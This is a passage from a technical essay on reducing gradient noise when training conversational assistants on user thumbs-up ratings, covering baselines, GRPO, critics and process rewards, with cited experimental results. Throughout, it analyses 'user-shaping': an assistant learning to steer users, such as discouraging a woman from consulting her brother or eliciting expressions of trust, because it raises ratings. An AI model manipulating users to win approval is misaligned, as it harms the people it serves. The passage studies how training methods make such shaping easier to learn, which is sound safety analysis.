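$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big] - \lVert\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R]\rVert^2.$$

Only the first term contains $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]},$$

and any other constant adds $\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *OBLR-PO*, derived the same formula for a model that writes one answer to each question.

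The constant baseline $b$ that minimizes variance is an average reward in which each conversation is weighted by the squared length of its score $S$. The estimator multiplies the error $R - b$ by $S$, so for the same error, a conversation with a score three times as long adds nine times as much to the variance, which is why it gets nine times the weight in the average.

The weighting can matter so much that subtracting the average reward is worse than subtracting nothing. Suppose that in a one-turn conversation the assistant sends message A 90% of the time and message B 10% of the time, and users press thumbs-up 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. The average reward is 0.74. Weighting the rewards by the squared score, which is 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, gives the best baseline, 0.26. The variance is 0.014 with the best baseline, 0.020 with no baseline and 0.035 with the average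 reward.

The weighting hardly matters, though, when the choice has only a small effect on the reward. In this example, the average reward and the best baseline differ by $(2p-1)\delta$, where $p$ is the probability of A and $\delta$ is the difference A makes to the chance of a thumbs-up. If $\delta = 0.02$, the two are never more than 0.02 apart.

In the two-choice example, A and B are equally likely and the squared score has no relation to the rating, so the best constant baseline is $\tfrac12$. Without a baseline, the noise scale would be $2T/\delta^2 - 1$, or about 50,000 conversations for ten turns and $\delta = 0.02$. This baseline halves that to the 25,000 found earlier, but the factor of $T$ remains because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the sum of the scores.

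### Differences between users

How much a better baseline can achieve depends on how much of the reward is predictable. Let $u$ stand for the user and her opening message. Let $V_1$ be her expected rating at the start, and $V_t$ her expected rating once the conversation has reached turn $t$. The variance of the reward then splits into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(V_1)}_{\text{between users}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(V_t - V_1)^2\big]}_{\text{earlier turns}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_t)^2\big]}_{\text{still to come}}.$$

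The third part covers the current message, every later turn and the user's final decision on whether to press the button. A baseline for turn $t$ can remove the first two parts but not the third, because nobody can predict the third at that point without knowing the message.

Suppose half the users give a good rating 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Ratings over a batch then average 0.5, with a variance of 0.25. Subtracting each user's own average as a baseline reduces the variance to $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The other 0.16 came from differences between users that the assistant did not cause.

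A developer doesn't know each user's true rate, but can estimate it from her earlier ratings. The average of $n$ earlier ratings leaves a variance of $0.09\,(1 + 1/n)$, so even one earlier rating beats the batch average. The following table applies this to the two-choice example with ten turns and $\delta = 0.02$, assuming that A raises every user's chance of a thumbs-up by the same amount:

| Baseline | Mean square of $R - b$ | Conversations |
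|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50,000 |
| Batch average | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| The user's previous rating | 0.18 | 18,000 |
| The user's true rate | 0.09 | 9,000 |

An analyst who knows that only the first turn matters also needs fewer conversations if she compares ratings within each type of user, about 900 instead of 2,500. Some of the variation that seemed random came from stable differences between users, so the statistical minimum number of conversations is lower once the developer can tell those users apart.

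Baselines speed up the learning of user-shaping as much as the learning of useful habits. If the first choice is whether to discourage the woman from asking her brother, a per-user baseline reduces the number of conversations needed to learn that choice by the same factor as it would for a helpful question. Better baselines therefore weaken whatever protection the noise gives against user-shaping.

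### Comparing conversations from the same start

GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE estimate the expected reward by running $G$ conversations from the same start. Leave-one-out REINFORCE compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The other conversations are independent of the messages in conversation $i$, so the proof above applies. The average reward of the other $G-1$ conversations is noisy, so the variance of the advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times what it would be if the baseline were the true expected reward.

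GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including $R_i$. This breaks the independence condition, as Huang and colleagues note, but the damage is slight, because

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,A_i.$$

Including the conversation's own reward in the baseline shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. The reduction is 25% for a group of four and less than 2% for a group of 64.

GRPO then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a thumbs-up with probability $m$, this is about $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$ in a large group. Dividing by it doubles the advantages when half the conversations succeed and multiplies them by about ten when 99% do. For any one start, signal and noise grow by the same factor, so the noise scale stays the same. Across many starts, the division changes how much weight each one gets, so training no longer follows the gradient of the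 plain average rating. In a small group, the standard deviation also depends on the sampled rewards, which adds a bias that shrinks as the group grows.

If every reward in a group is the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. With eight conversations per group, the chance of this is less than 1% for a user who gives a thumbs-up half the time, 43% for one who gives it 90% of the time, and 92% for one who gives it 99% of the time. When exactly one of the eight conversations gets a thumbs-down, GRPO gives it an advantage of about −2.6 and each of the others about +0.4. So for users who are nearly always satisfied, learning depends on a few bad conversations.

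ReMax, another method that Huang and colleagues compare, needs only one extra run. The model answers again, always choosing its most likely token, and the reward for that answer is the baseline.

All these methods need at least two conversations that start from the same state. Simulated users can provide them if their personality and mood stay the same each time, but live users can't.

A developer could instead group different people who sent similar opening messages. If each group is a random mix of the generous and grudging users above, its average carries no information about any one member. With groups of eight, the variance is then $0.25 \times 8/7 \approx 0.29$, slightly higher than with a batch average. For live users, a record of each person's past ratings is probably the better baseline.

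### Weighting the group average by the score

The groups above use a plain average, although the best constant weights each reward by the squared score. Huang and colleagues tested a weighted version on mathematics questions. For each answer, they computed the weighted average from the other answers in its group, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer. They also adjusted the learning rate at every step, making it proportional to

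$$\frac{B}{B + \mathcal{B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of answers in the batch and $\mathcal{B}$ is the noise scale. At a batch size equal to the noise scale, the learning rate is half its maximum.

They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 60 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers to each. Their method had the best or joint-best score on all five test sets with the smaller model, and on four with the larger one. But the margins over GRPO on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, were only 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points. On AMC23, where one problem is worth 2.5 points, their method scored 47.5% with the larger model, against 55.0% for leave-one-out REINFORCE. Because the method changes both the baseline and the learning rate, we can't tell from these results how much the baseline contributed.

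*The Optimal Token Baseline*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives each token position its own baseline. For answer $i$ in a group of $N$, it adds up the squared scores of the tokens so far, a total it calls realized energy:

$$W_t^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\lVert s_j^{(i)}\rVert^2, \qquad B_t = \frac{\sum_i R_i\,W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}.$$

An answer with many surprising tokens up to position $t$ therefore gets more weight in the baseline at that position. With a terminal reward, $R_i$ is the same at every position, so the baseline changes from one position to the next only because the weights do.

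Computing each squared score exactly would take a separate backward pass through the network for every token. The method replaces it with

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(a_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2,$$

where $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model has already calculated these probabilities. If it chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.02 for the likely token and 1.62 for the unlikely one. The ratio of 81 is the same as for the squared scores in the example above.

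The derivation is less rigorous than the word "optimal" suggests. The exact solution contains products of different tokens' scores, which the researchers simplify by assuming that scores within an answer tend to point in the same direction. That can't hold on average for answers from the current policy, because the product of two different tokens' scores averages zero, as in the proof of the linear bound. They also assume that the energy still to come is similar for all answers to a question.

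The baseline also includes the answer's own reward. With a plain average, this only shortens the gradient. With a weighted average, it shrinks each answer's update by that answer's share of the group's energy, so an answer with half the energy loses half its update. This can change the gradient's direction, especially in a group of four. It also shrinks the updates from the noisiest answers, which may be part of why the method is stable.

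The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, which used mathematics problems marked by a program. In one setting, the model wrote a single answer. In the other, it could write and run Python code over as many as five turns. Both used batches of 128 and, in the main comparison, groups of 16. These are the peak scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students:

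| Method | Single answer, 2024 | Single answer, 2025 | Five turns, 2024 | Five turns, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
| One weighted baseline per question | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

The gains over GRPO were larger with five turns, where most of the other methods collapsed within about 100 training steps. Only SimpleTIR, which discards invalid attempts, lasted longer, and it came closest, with 37.9 and 26.7. Training with the new baseline stayed stable even with a limit of ten turns.

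With the new baseline, groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 while generating 66% fewer tokens for single answers and 68% fewer for tool use. The weights seem to matter, because training collapsed early when the researchers used answer length instead of energy. Answers of equal length varied widely in energy, and longer answers often had less energy than shorter ones in the same group.

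These savings may not hold when people rate the answers. A program graded the answers in the experiments and always gives the same answer the same mark, so the experiments had none of the noise that comes from a user's final decision.

### When the conversation has moved on

A baseline estimated at the start can be badly out of date by the middle of a conversation. Given the user and the transcript so far, the mean square of the advantage is

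$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2 \mid u, h_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-V_t)^2 \mid u, h_t\big] + (V_t - b)^2.$$

A group baseline is an estimate of $V_1$. If the squared score at turn $t$ is unrelated to the final reward once the transcript is given, using $V_1$ instead of $V_t$ adds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s_t\rVert^2\,(V_t - V_1)^2\big]$$

to the variance of that turn's contribution. This is the mismatch term, which *SocialRL* also derives for dialogues. Apart from the squared score, it is the middle part of the split above, the effect of earlier turns. It is zero at turn 1. The average squared gap can only stay the same or grow after that, because each turn reveals more about how the conversation will end.

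Suppose 60% of conversations that open like the woman's end in a thumbs-up, and the reward $R$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. In turn 4 the assistant overwrites her draft, and her chance of giving a thumbs-up falls to 10%. For the messages after that, the mean square of $R - b$ is 0.10 with no baseline, 0.34 with the starting baseline of 0.6, and 0.09 with the current value of 0.1. With this reward, an outdated baseline is noisier than no baseline whenever it is more than twice the current value.

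However, the starting baseline still helps on average over all conversations from that opening. It reduces the mean square from 0.60 to 0.24, because most conversations don't go so badly. It does harm overall only if the scores are much larger in the conversations that have gone wrong. *From Outcomes to Actions* gives a reason they might be. After several rounds of tool feedback, models produce more improbable tokens, such as meaningless or repetitive text, and these can have large scores.

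When an attempt at user-shaping comes early, the mismatch at that turn is small because little has happened yet. The mismatch adds noise mainly to later turns, and that noise affects the early habit only to the extent that the scores of the early and later turns overlap. In the two-choice example, $V_t$ moves by $\delta/2$ after the first choice, so the mismatch is $\delta^2/4$, or 0.0001 when $\delta = 0.02$, compared with a reward variance of 0.25. Even a perfectly up-to-date baseline would barely change the factor of $T$ in this example.

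*From Outcomes to Actions* measured the mismatch in a task where a model answers questions by querying a search engine over several turns. The chance of a correct answer rises sharply after a successful search and falls sharply after a failed one. The researchers estimated $V_t$ by grouping points at which the model had received identical search results. The squared gap between $V_t$ and GRPO's fixed baseline could grow as they raised the limit on turns.

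They also trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on search, with up to four turns, and on TextCraft, a crafting game with up to 30. They compared PPO, whose critic predicts a separate value at each point, with GRPO in groups of eight and with their own method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO). HPO keeps GRPO's advantage and adds a second one for each step, based on how closely the step resembles those in successful attempts. The search scores are averages over seven sets of questions, and the TextCraft scores are success rates, all in per cent:

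| Method | Search, 3B | Search, 7B | TextCraft, 3B | TextCraft, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 40.5 | 76 | 89 |
| GRPO | 34.7 | 39.5 | 81 | 87 |
| HPO, current successes | 37.5 | 44.1 | 84 | 93 |
| HPO, stored successes | 39.2 | 43.9 | 86 | 93 |

PPO and GRPO scored close to each other on search, and GRPO was five points ahead with the smaller model on TextCraft. The mismatch therefore can't be the only thing that decided the outcome, since PPO should then have clearly beaten GRPO, especially in the longer task. But GRPO was less stable. Its 7B search scores varied by 3.6 points across three runs, against 1.5 for PPO, and its reward sometimes collapsed during training. The final scores partly hide this instability, because the researchers reported the saved version of each model that did best on the test questions.

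HPO's advantage over GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch either. The version of HPO with stored successes had eight correct attempts for every question, which neither PPO nor GRPO received. It could therefore keep learning when all eight new attempts failed, whereas GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

Grouping points by identical search results works because a search engine returns the same documents to many attempts. Users rarely write the same reply twice, so nearly every real conversation is unique after a few turns. A developer then has to estimate $V_t$ from conversations that are similar but not identical.

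## Critics that predict the final reward at each turn

A critic makes this estimate. It reads a transcript and predicts the final reward as a single number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer. Each finished conversation provides $T$ training examples, one per turn, each pairing the transcript up to that turn with the user's final rating. Training reduces the squared error between predictions and ratings. The average rating for a given transcript minimises that error, so with enough data the prediction approaches $V_t$.

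A critic can serve as a baseline that stays up to date. It can also replace the final reward, which changes the noise much more.

### Temporal-difference errors

Suppose the critic gives the woman's conversation a 60% chance of a thumbs-up at the start of turn 4, and a 10% chance after the assistant has overwritten her draft and she has replied. The drop of 0.5 is evidence about turn 4 in particular, and it is available six turns before the rating. Such a change in prediction is called a temporal-difference error:

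$$e_t = V_{t+1} - V_t \quad (t < T), \qquad e_T = R - V_T.$$

The errors of a whole conversation add up to $R - V_1$, the gap between the final rating and the first prediction. If the critic is exact, each error averages zero given everything that came before, so errors at different turns are uncorrelated and their mean squares add up as well. For a given user and opening message,

$$\text{Var}(R) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[e_t^2].$$

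REINFORCE multiplies every score by the whole surprise in the rating, so the rating's variance contributes to the gradient's variance once per turn. A lower-variance estimator multiplies each score $s_t$ only by the error $e_t$. If the squared score averages $C$ and is unrelated to the error, this estimator's variance is at most $C\,\text{Var}(R)$ for a given start, without the factor of $T$ in the linear bound. The mean gradient doesn't change, because $V_{t+1}$, averaged over the user's possible replies, is the expected reward after message $a_t$.

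### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually combines the errors by generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t = e_t + \lambda e_{t+1} + \lambda^2 e_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t} e_T,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum collapses to $R - V_t$, so the critic is only a baseline, and its mistakes can't change the mean gradient. At $\lambda = 0$ only $e_t$ remains, and every turn except the last relies entirely on the critic's next prediction. This is full bootstrapping.

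The user's actual rating enters only through $e_T$, so its weight at turn $t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}$. At $\lambda = 0.9$, that weight is 0.39 for the first message of a ten-turn conversation.

### The critic in the two-choice example

In the two-choice example, an exact critic predicts $\tfrac12$ before the first choice. Its prediction changes to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ after A or $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ after B, then stays the same until the rating arrives.

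When used only as a baseline, this critic barely lowers the noise scale, from $T/\delta^2 - 1$ to $T/\delta^2 - T$, because the mismatch it removes is so small. With ten turns and $\delta = 0.02$, it saves nine conversations out of about 25,000.

With full bootstrapping, turn 1 contributes $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{\delta}{4}$ in every conversation, whichever message the assistant chose. Turns 2 to $T-1$ contribute zero, because the prediction doesn't change. Only turn $T$ is noisy, because that is when the user decides about the button. The noise scale is $1/\delta^2 - 1$, or about 2,500 conversations, for any length of two or more turns.

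For values of $\lambda$ in between, the noise scale is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\delta^2} - 1\Big)\,\frac{1-\lambda^{2T}}{1-\lambda^2}.$$

These figures assume an exact critic. Now take one that has not picked up the effect of the first choice and predicts $\tfrac12$ throughout. The first message then gets credit only from $e_T$, so the mean gradient shrinks to $\lambda^{T-1}\delta/4$ while most of the noise remains. For ten turns and $\delta = 0.02$, the noise scales in conversations are:

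| $\lambda$ | Exact critic | Critic that misses the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.95 | 16,400 | 41,400 |
| 0.9 | 11,600 | 77,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,300 | 870 million |
| 0 | 2,500 | no signal at any number |

The difference grows with the length of the conversation. At fifty turns and $\lambda = 0.9$, the exact critic needs about 13,000 conversations and the other critic needs about 400 million. Bootstrapping reduces noise from the user by relying on the critic, so it helps only if the critic has already learned the effect in question.

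### What the critic must learn first

An exact critic already contains the information that training is meant to find. If it also predicted the rating after the last message, a developer could use that prediction in place of $R$, and a single conversation would give the true gradient without noise. The statistical limit would still apply, but to training the critic.

The critic has to learn that its predictions after A and after B should differ by $\delta$. Suppose it learns this from $n$ conversations, half opening with A and half with B. The difference between the two average ratings has a variance of about $1/n$, so its typical error is as large as $\delta$ when $n = 1/\delta^2$. That is 2,500 conversations, the same number the analyst needed in the earlier sections.

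Even this assumes a critic built to look only at the first turn. If the critic instead fits a separate effect for each of the $T$ choices, using the same batch of conversations, every fitted effect has the same error, and the shared parameter adds up all $T$ of them. Bootstrapping at every turn, including a prediction after the last message, then gives exactly the REINFORCE estimate, with a noise scale of $T/\delta^2$.

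So a critic reduces the number of conversations needed only if it uses information beyond the ratings in the current batch. It may have learned from older conversations, including some from another version of the assistant. It may also generalise, for example by treating many differently worded expressions of annoyance as signs of the same low rating. Both sources of information matter for user-shaping.

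### Decision density

If most turns in a conversation don't affect the rating, a critic has more noise to remove. Pernot and Retault made this precise for terminal rewards by calling a turn routine if the probability distribution of the final reward is the same for every action the policy might take there, and critical otherwise. The decision density is the expected number of critical turns divided by $T$. We write it as $d$ because $\rho$ already stands for the overlap between turns.

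Under a method such as GRPO, routine turns add noise but no signal. With an exact critic, their advantage is zero every time, so they add neither. Pernot and Retault hold the number of critical turns fixed and add routine ones, and find that the ratio of the two signal-to-noise ratios grows as

$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{critic}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{GRPO}}} \;\propto\; d^{-1/2}.$$

The two-choice example has one critical turn, so $d = 1/T$. In this example, bootstrapping divides the noise scale by $T$, which multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{T}$, as the law predicts.

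On this account, length matters only through the number of routine turns, so a critic may not be worth using in a long conversation where every message affects the outcome. The law is also an upper limit on how much a critic can help. It assumes that the assistant still varies its routine messages, but a nearly deterministic policy adds little noise there to remove. Real turns are also rarely exactly routine, so some noise from them remains even with a good critic.

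Critic errors bring back part of the noise too. If they average out to zero in the gradient and add a variance of $\sigma^2$ per turn, the ratio becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d + \sigma^2}}.$$

Without the constants, a density of 0.02 gives a ratio of about 7 with an exact critic and about 3 if $\sigma^2$ is 0.08. Once $\sigma^2$ is well above the density, adding routine turns no longer increases the critic's advantage. This result doesn't account for systematic error, such as that of the critic that misses the first choice. Pernot and Retault note that systematic error can point the update in the wrong direction.

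They tested the law in an artificial environment called Diluted Doors. An agent makes four critical choices, each among four doors with one correct, and its reward at the end is the fraction it got right. Between these choices they insert up to 50 routine turns, in which all four options leave the agent with the same prospects. The agent is a small transformer with about 30,000 parameters. Its choices are nearly random at the start, so a formula gives the exact value of every state.

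The exact critic's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.30 times that of the GRPO-like estimator with no routine turns, and 17.41 times with 50 routine turns per choice ($d = 1/51$). The fitted exponent was −0.508, close to −0.5. Squaring 17.41 gives a noise scale about 300 times smaller.

Training improved far less. At the lowest density, the GRPO-like method took 225 steps to reach an average reward of 0.9, while the method with a critic took 102. Within matched pairs of runs, the critic made training faster by an average factor of 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.5. With no routine turns, the two methods were equally fast.

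Part of this gap probably comes from the critic, which was no longer exact. In the training runs, the researchers estimated each value by averaging eight fresh runs from that state. Their 17-fold figure also describes only the untrained policy, and training changes how random the policy is on both kinds of turn. Finally, the comparison is in training steps, so it leaves out the compute used for the fresh runs. With 204 turns and eight runs per state, each trajectory needs more than 1,600 partial runs.

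The environment is deterministic, and the experiments include neither language-model agents nor learned critics. Pernot and Retault note that nobody has measured the decision density of such agents, so the 17-fold figure can't be assumed to hold for conversations.

### Critic bias and batch size

Wei and colleagues studied the effects of the systematic errors that learned critics make. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of trajectories per update from 4 to 65,536. They expected PPO to do best with small batches and GRPO to catch up as batches grew, because a larger batch averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

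They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's mean gradient and the true one, so it is 1 for a method that points in the right direction on average. The other number is the noise scale, $\mathcal{B}$. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is then approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \mathcal{B}/B}}.$$

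In an invented example, a critic has $c = 0.8$ and a noise scale of 1,000, while a critic-free method has $c = 1$ and a noise scale of 4,000. At 256 trajectories, the critic's update has the higher cosine, at 0.36 compared with 0.25. By 16,384 trajectories, the critic-free method is ahead, at 0.90 compared with 0.78. The cosines are equal at about 4,300 trajectories.

To check this account, Wei and colleagues approximated the true gradient using about two million trajectories for each policy in the two control tasks described earlier, the pendulum and the running figure (HalfCheetah). In HalfCheetah, the formula's median error was 0.003. GRPO always had better alignment than PPO there, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. When PPO relied heavily on its critic, it lost more alignment as training went on.

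GRPO's noise scale rose with length in both tasks, from 13 at 5 actions to 533 at 200 on the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, so PPO kept its lead up to larger batches in longer tasks. On the pendulum, GRPO led the most heavily bootstrapped PPO with batches of at least 4 trajectories at the shortest length, at least 256 at 25 actions, and only at 65,536 at 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with lighter bootstrapping still led at the largest batch.

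A setting $\alpha$ controlled the amount of bootstrapping through $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$, where $T$ is the number of actions or tokens in these experiments. In long tasks, the final reward's weight at the first action is about 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

The language-model experiments followed the same pattern. On mathematics problems that the model answered in a single turn, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at 4 and 16 trajectories, and GRPO led or tied from 1,024. They also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to complete tasks at a command line, in at most 64 turns and typically 26 to 30. Its average scores on two sets of test tasks, in per cent, were:

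| Trajectories per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

By their estimate, PPO with 128 trajectories matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the compute, 91 GPU-hours against 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for training the critic beforehand, but PPO would still use less compute if they were included. At 2,048 trajectories, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. Each of these command-line results comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

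In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with the lightest bootstrapping at every batch size, so the critic seems to have helped mostly as an up-to-date baseline. The two-choice example gives the opposite result because its first choice barely changes the expected reward, whereas the expected reward in a control task can change a great deal during an episode.

The critics in these experiments also had information that the policy lacked, such as the reference solution to a mathematics problem or the hidden tests for a command-line task. This information doesn't bias the baseline, because it is fixed beforehand and hidden from the policy. In mathematics, it greatly improved predictions late in an answer. At the last token, the critic explained 97% of the variance in reward with the information and 53% without it. But the two critics predicted about equally well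 near the start of an answer, and the better late predictions made little difference to the trained models, whose scores on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 points.

### Critics that work turn by turn

When PPO trains a language model, it normally treats each token as a separate action, so its critic makes a prediction at every token. Bootstrapping must then pass credit back through many steps. If each message has 200 tokens, the first message of a ten-turn conversation is about 1,800 tokens from the last. With $\lambda = 0.99$ per token, the final error reaches the first message with a weight of about one in 70 million, compared with 0.91 when the same $\lambda$ is applied per turn.

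*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a two-level method. The upper level learns a value for each whole message, and the lower level chooses the tokens within it. The upper level trains two networks, $Q$ and $V$, on stored conversations. It moves $Q$ for a message towards any immediate reward plus the value of the transcript after the user's reply. It moves $V$ towards the average of $Q$ over messages the current policy would send at that point.

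Each step of this learning needs only the user's reply to a given message. How the user replies to that message doesn't depend on the policy, so old conversations remain usable without the product of probability ratios that makes reuse so noisy for REINFORCE. The lower part then has the assistant write new messages for stored transcripts and rewards each one with $Q - V$, without needing a user's reply. The user's unpredictability therefore affects the policy update only through errors in $Q$ and $V$.

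Zhou and colleagues report that this approach needed about a hundredth as many samples as methods such as PPO that learn only from fresh conversations. Much of that reduction presumably comes from reusing old data, which those methods discard.

VinePPO, described in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, removes the learned critic and estimates $V_t$ by averaging the rewards of several continuations run from the same point. This avoids the critic's systematic errors but adds sampling noise. In the two-choice example with ten turns and $\delta = 0.02$, averaging eight continuations at every turn and bootstrapping from the averages gives a noise scale of about 8,400 conversations, a third of the figure for REINFORCE. But each conversation also requires 80 continuations, so a batch at the noise scale takes about 15 times as many turns in total as it does with REINFORCE.

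Restarting a conversation halfway also requires more than its text, because feeding the transcript back into a system doesn't restore state that the transcript doesn't contain (*From Reasoning to Agentic*). A simulated user, for example, would have to resume with the same mood and intentions.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, kept PPO but treated each reply as a single action. Their critic makes one prediction per turn, after the last token of the user's message or the tool's output, and the resulting advantage applies to the entire reply. They argue that token-level critics are hard to train because the transcript grows by one token at a time within a reply but by a whole block of outside text between replies.

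They tested the method on WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The average rewards, which use a different scale for each task, were:

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
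| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Having any critic helped mainly by preventing training from collapsing. Switching from the token-level version to the turn-level version helped clearly in Sokoban but only slightly in WebShop. The turn-level version also clips whole replies at once, which blocked many more of the largest policy changes, so some of the gain may not come from the critic.

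Li and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.9$ and a discount factor of 0.99, both applied per turn, worked well. Token-level PPO trained only with both values fixed at 1. The method was still sensitive to learning rates. The critic's had to be five to ten times the policy's, and small changes to either could make training fail.

PPO also worked best when every run in a batch started from a different question. The paper's explanation is that the critic generalises better from varied examples. GRPO needs repeated runs from the same start, and live users can't provide them, which is a practical argument for using a critic.

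### What a critic does to user-shaping

Suppose that after the assistant's remark about relatives, the woman replies, "Good point, I'll trust your judgement on this." A critic trained on many conversations may have learned that users who express trust tend to press thumbs-up. Its prediction rises as soon as she writes this, and the remark gets credit in turn 2, without the noise from the eight turns that follow.

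Using the critic's predictions can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed to detect the remark's effect. Suppose users who express trust give a thumbs-up ten percentage points more often than other users, and the remark raises the share who express it from 40% to 60%. The remark then raises the chance of a thumbs-up by $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. Detecting this from ratings takes about 2,500 conversations, some with the remark and some without. Detecting it from the critic's predictions takes about 24, because a change from 40% to 60% in the share of users who express trust is easy to see.

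The critic must first learn that trust predicts ratings. If about half of all users express trust, detecting a ten-point difference in ratings requires on the order of 100 conversations, which can be about anything and need not mention a brother. The assistant can therefore learn a rare form of shaping from a few examples, as long as the shaping produces a reaction that the critic has learned from other conversations to associate with higher ratings. Of the methods covered so far, this one weakens the protective effect of noise the most.

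The same shortcut can go wrong if, for example, trusting users give high ratings because they are generous people, and getting someone else to express trust doesn't raise their rating. A critic that has learned only the general pattern will still credit the remark that elicited the trust. Training then reinforces a way of influencing users that doesn't even raise the real reward, and larger batches won't correct this because the error is in the critic. A value of $\lambda$ closer to 1 gives the actual rating more weight but brings back the noise.

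Now suppose she replies "OK" and pastes in the next paragraph. She has decided not to show the letter to her brother, but nothing she writes reveals it. An exact critic would still credit the remark, because the remark is part of the transcript and the value $V_3$ includes its average effect on the rating. A learned critic can pick up that effect only from the final ratings of conversations with similar remarks, and it again needs about 2,500 such conversations. Until then, it behaves like the critic that misses the first choice. The bootstrapped predictions omit the effect, so only the noisy final reward carries it back to turn 2, with a weight that shrinks at every turn. In this case a critic with low $\lambda$ does protect users, but only until it learns the effect.

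The evidence often arrives late. She might mention in turn 7 that she didn't bother her brother with the letter after all. If the critic's prediction rises then, full bootstrapping credits only the message the assistant has just sent, which may have been about commas. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the remark in turn 2 receives 59% of the change. A critic trained as in ArCHer can pass the credit further back over the course of training, because a higher value at turn 8 becomes the target for turn 7, and so on back to the remark. Wei and colleagues instead trained every prediction directly on the final reward, so their predictions don't depend on this chain of targets.

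Hidden states cause a worse problem if the critic learns from conversations that someone else conducted. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives an example in which a hidden fact determines the action, the recorded text is always the same, and every recorded outcome is good. The records would look identical whether the action raised the average outcome by a half or lowered it by a half. Logs from human support staff could have this flaw if the staff chose their words partly by a customer's tone of voice. The problem doesn't arise when the assistant samples its own messages from the transcript alone, because nothing hidden can then affect which message it sends.

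With simulated users, a developer can also give the critic the simulated person's hidden mood and beliefs as they were before each message, just as Wei and colleagues gave their critic the hidden tests. The critic could then credit the remark in turn 2 even if the simulated woman answered only "OK".

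## Process rewards: paying for individual turns

A critic estimates from final ratings how much each message helped. A developer can also give the assistant a process reward, a number $r_t$ for each turn $t$. It can come from a judge who reads the message, a calculation based on the final outcome, or the change in a running measure of how well the conversation is going.

The effect on noise and on behaviour also depends on how far back each reward counts. If rewards flow back, message $t$ gets credit for its own reward and for everything that follows:

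$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k + R.$$

Under own-turn credit, message $t$ gets credit for $r_t$ alone.

### Turns judged on their own merits

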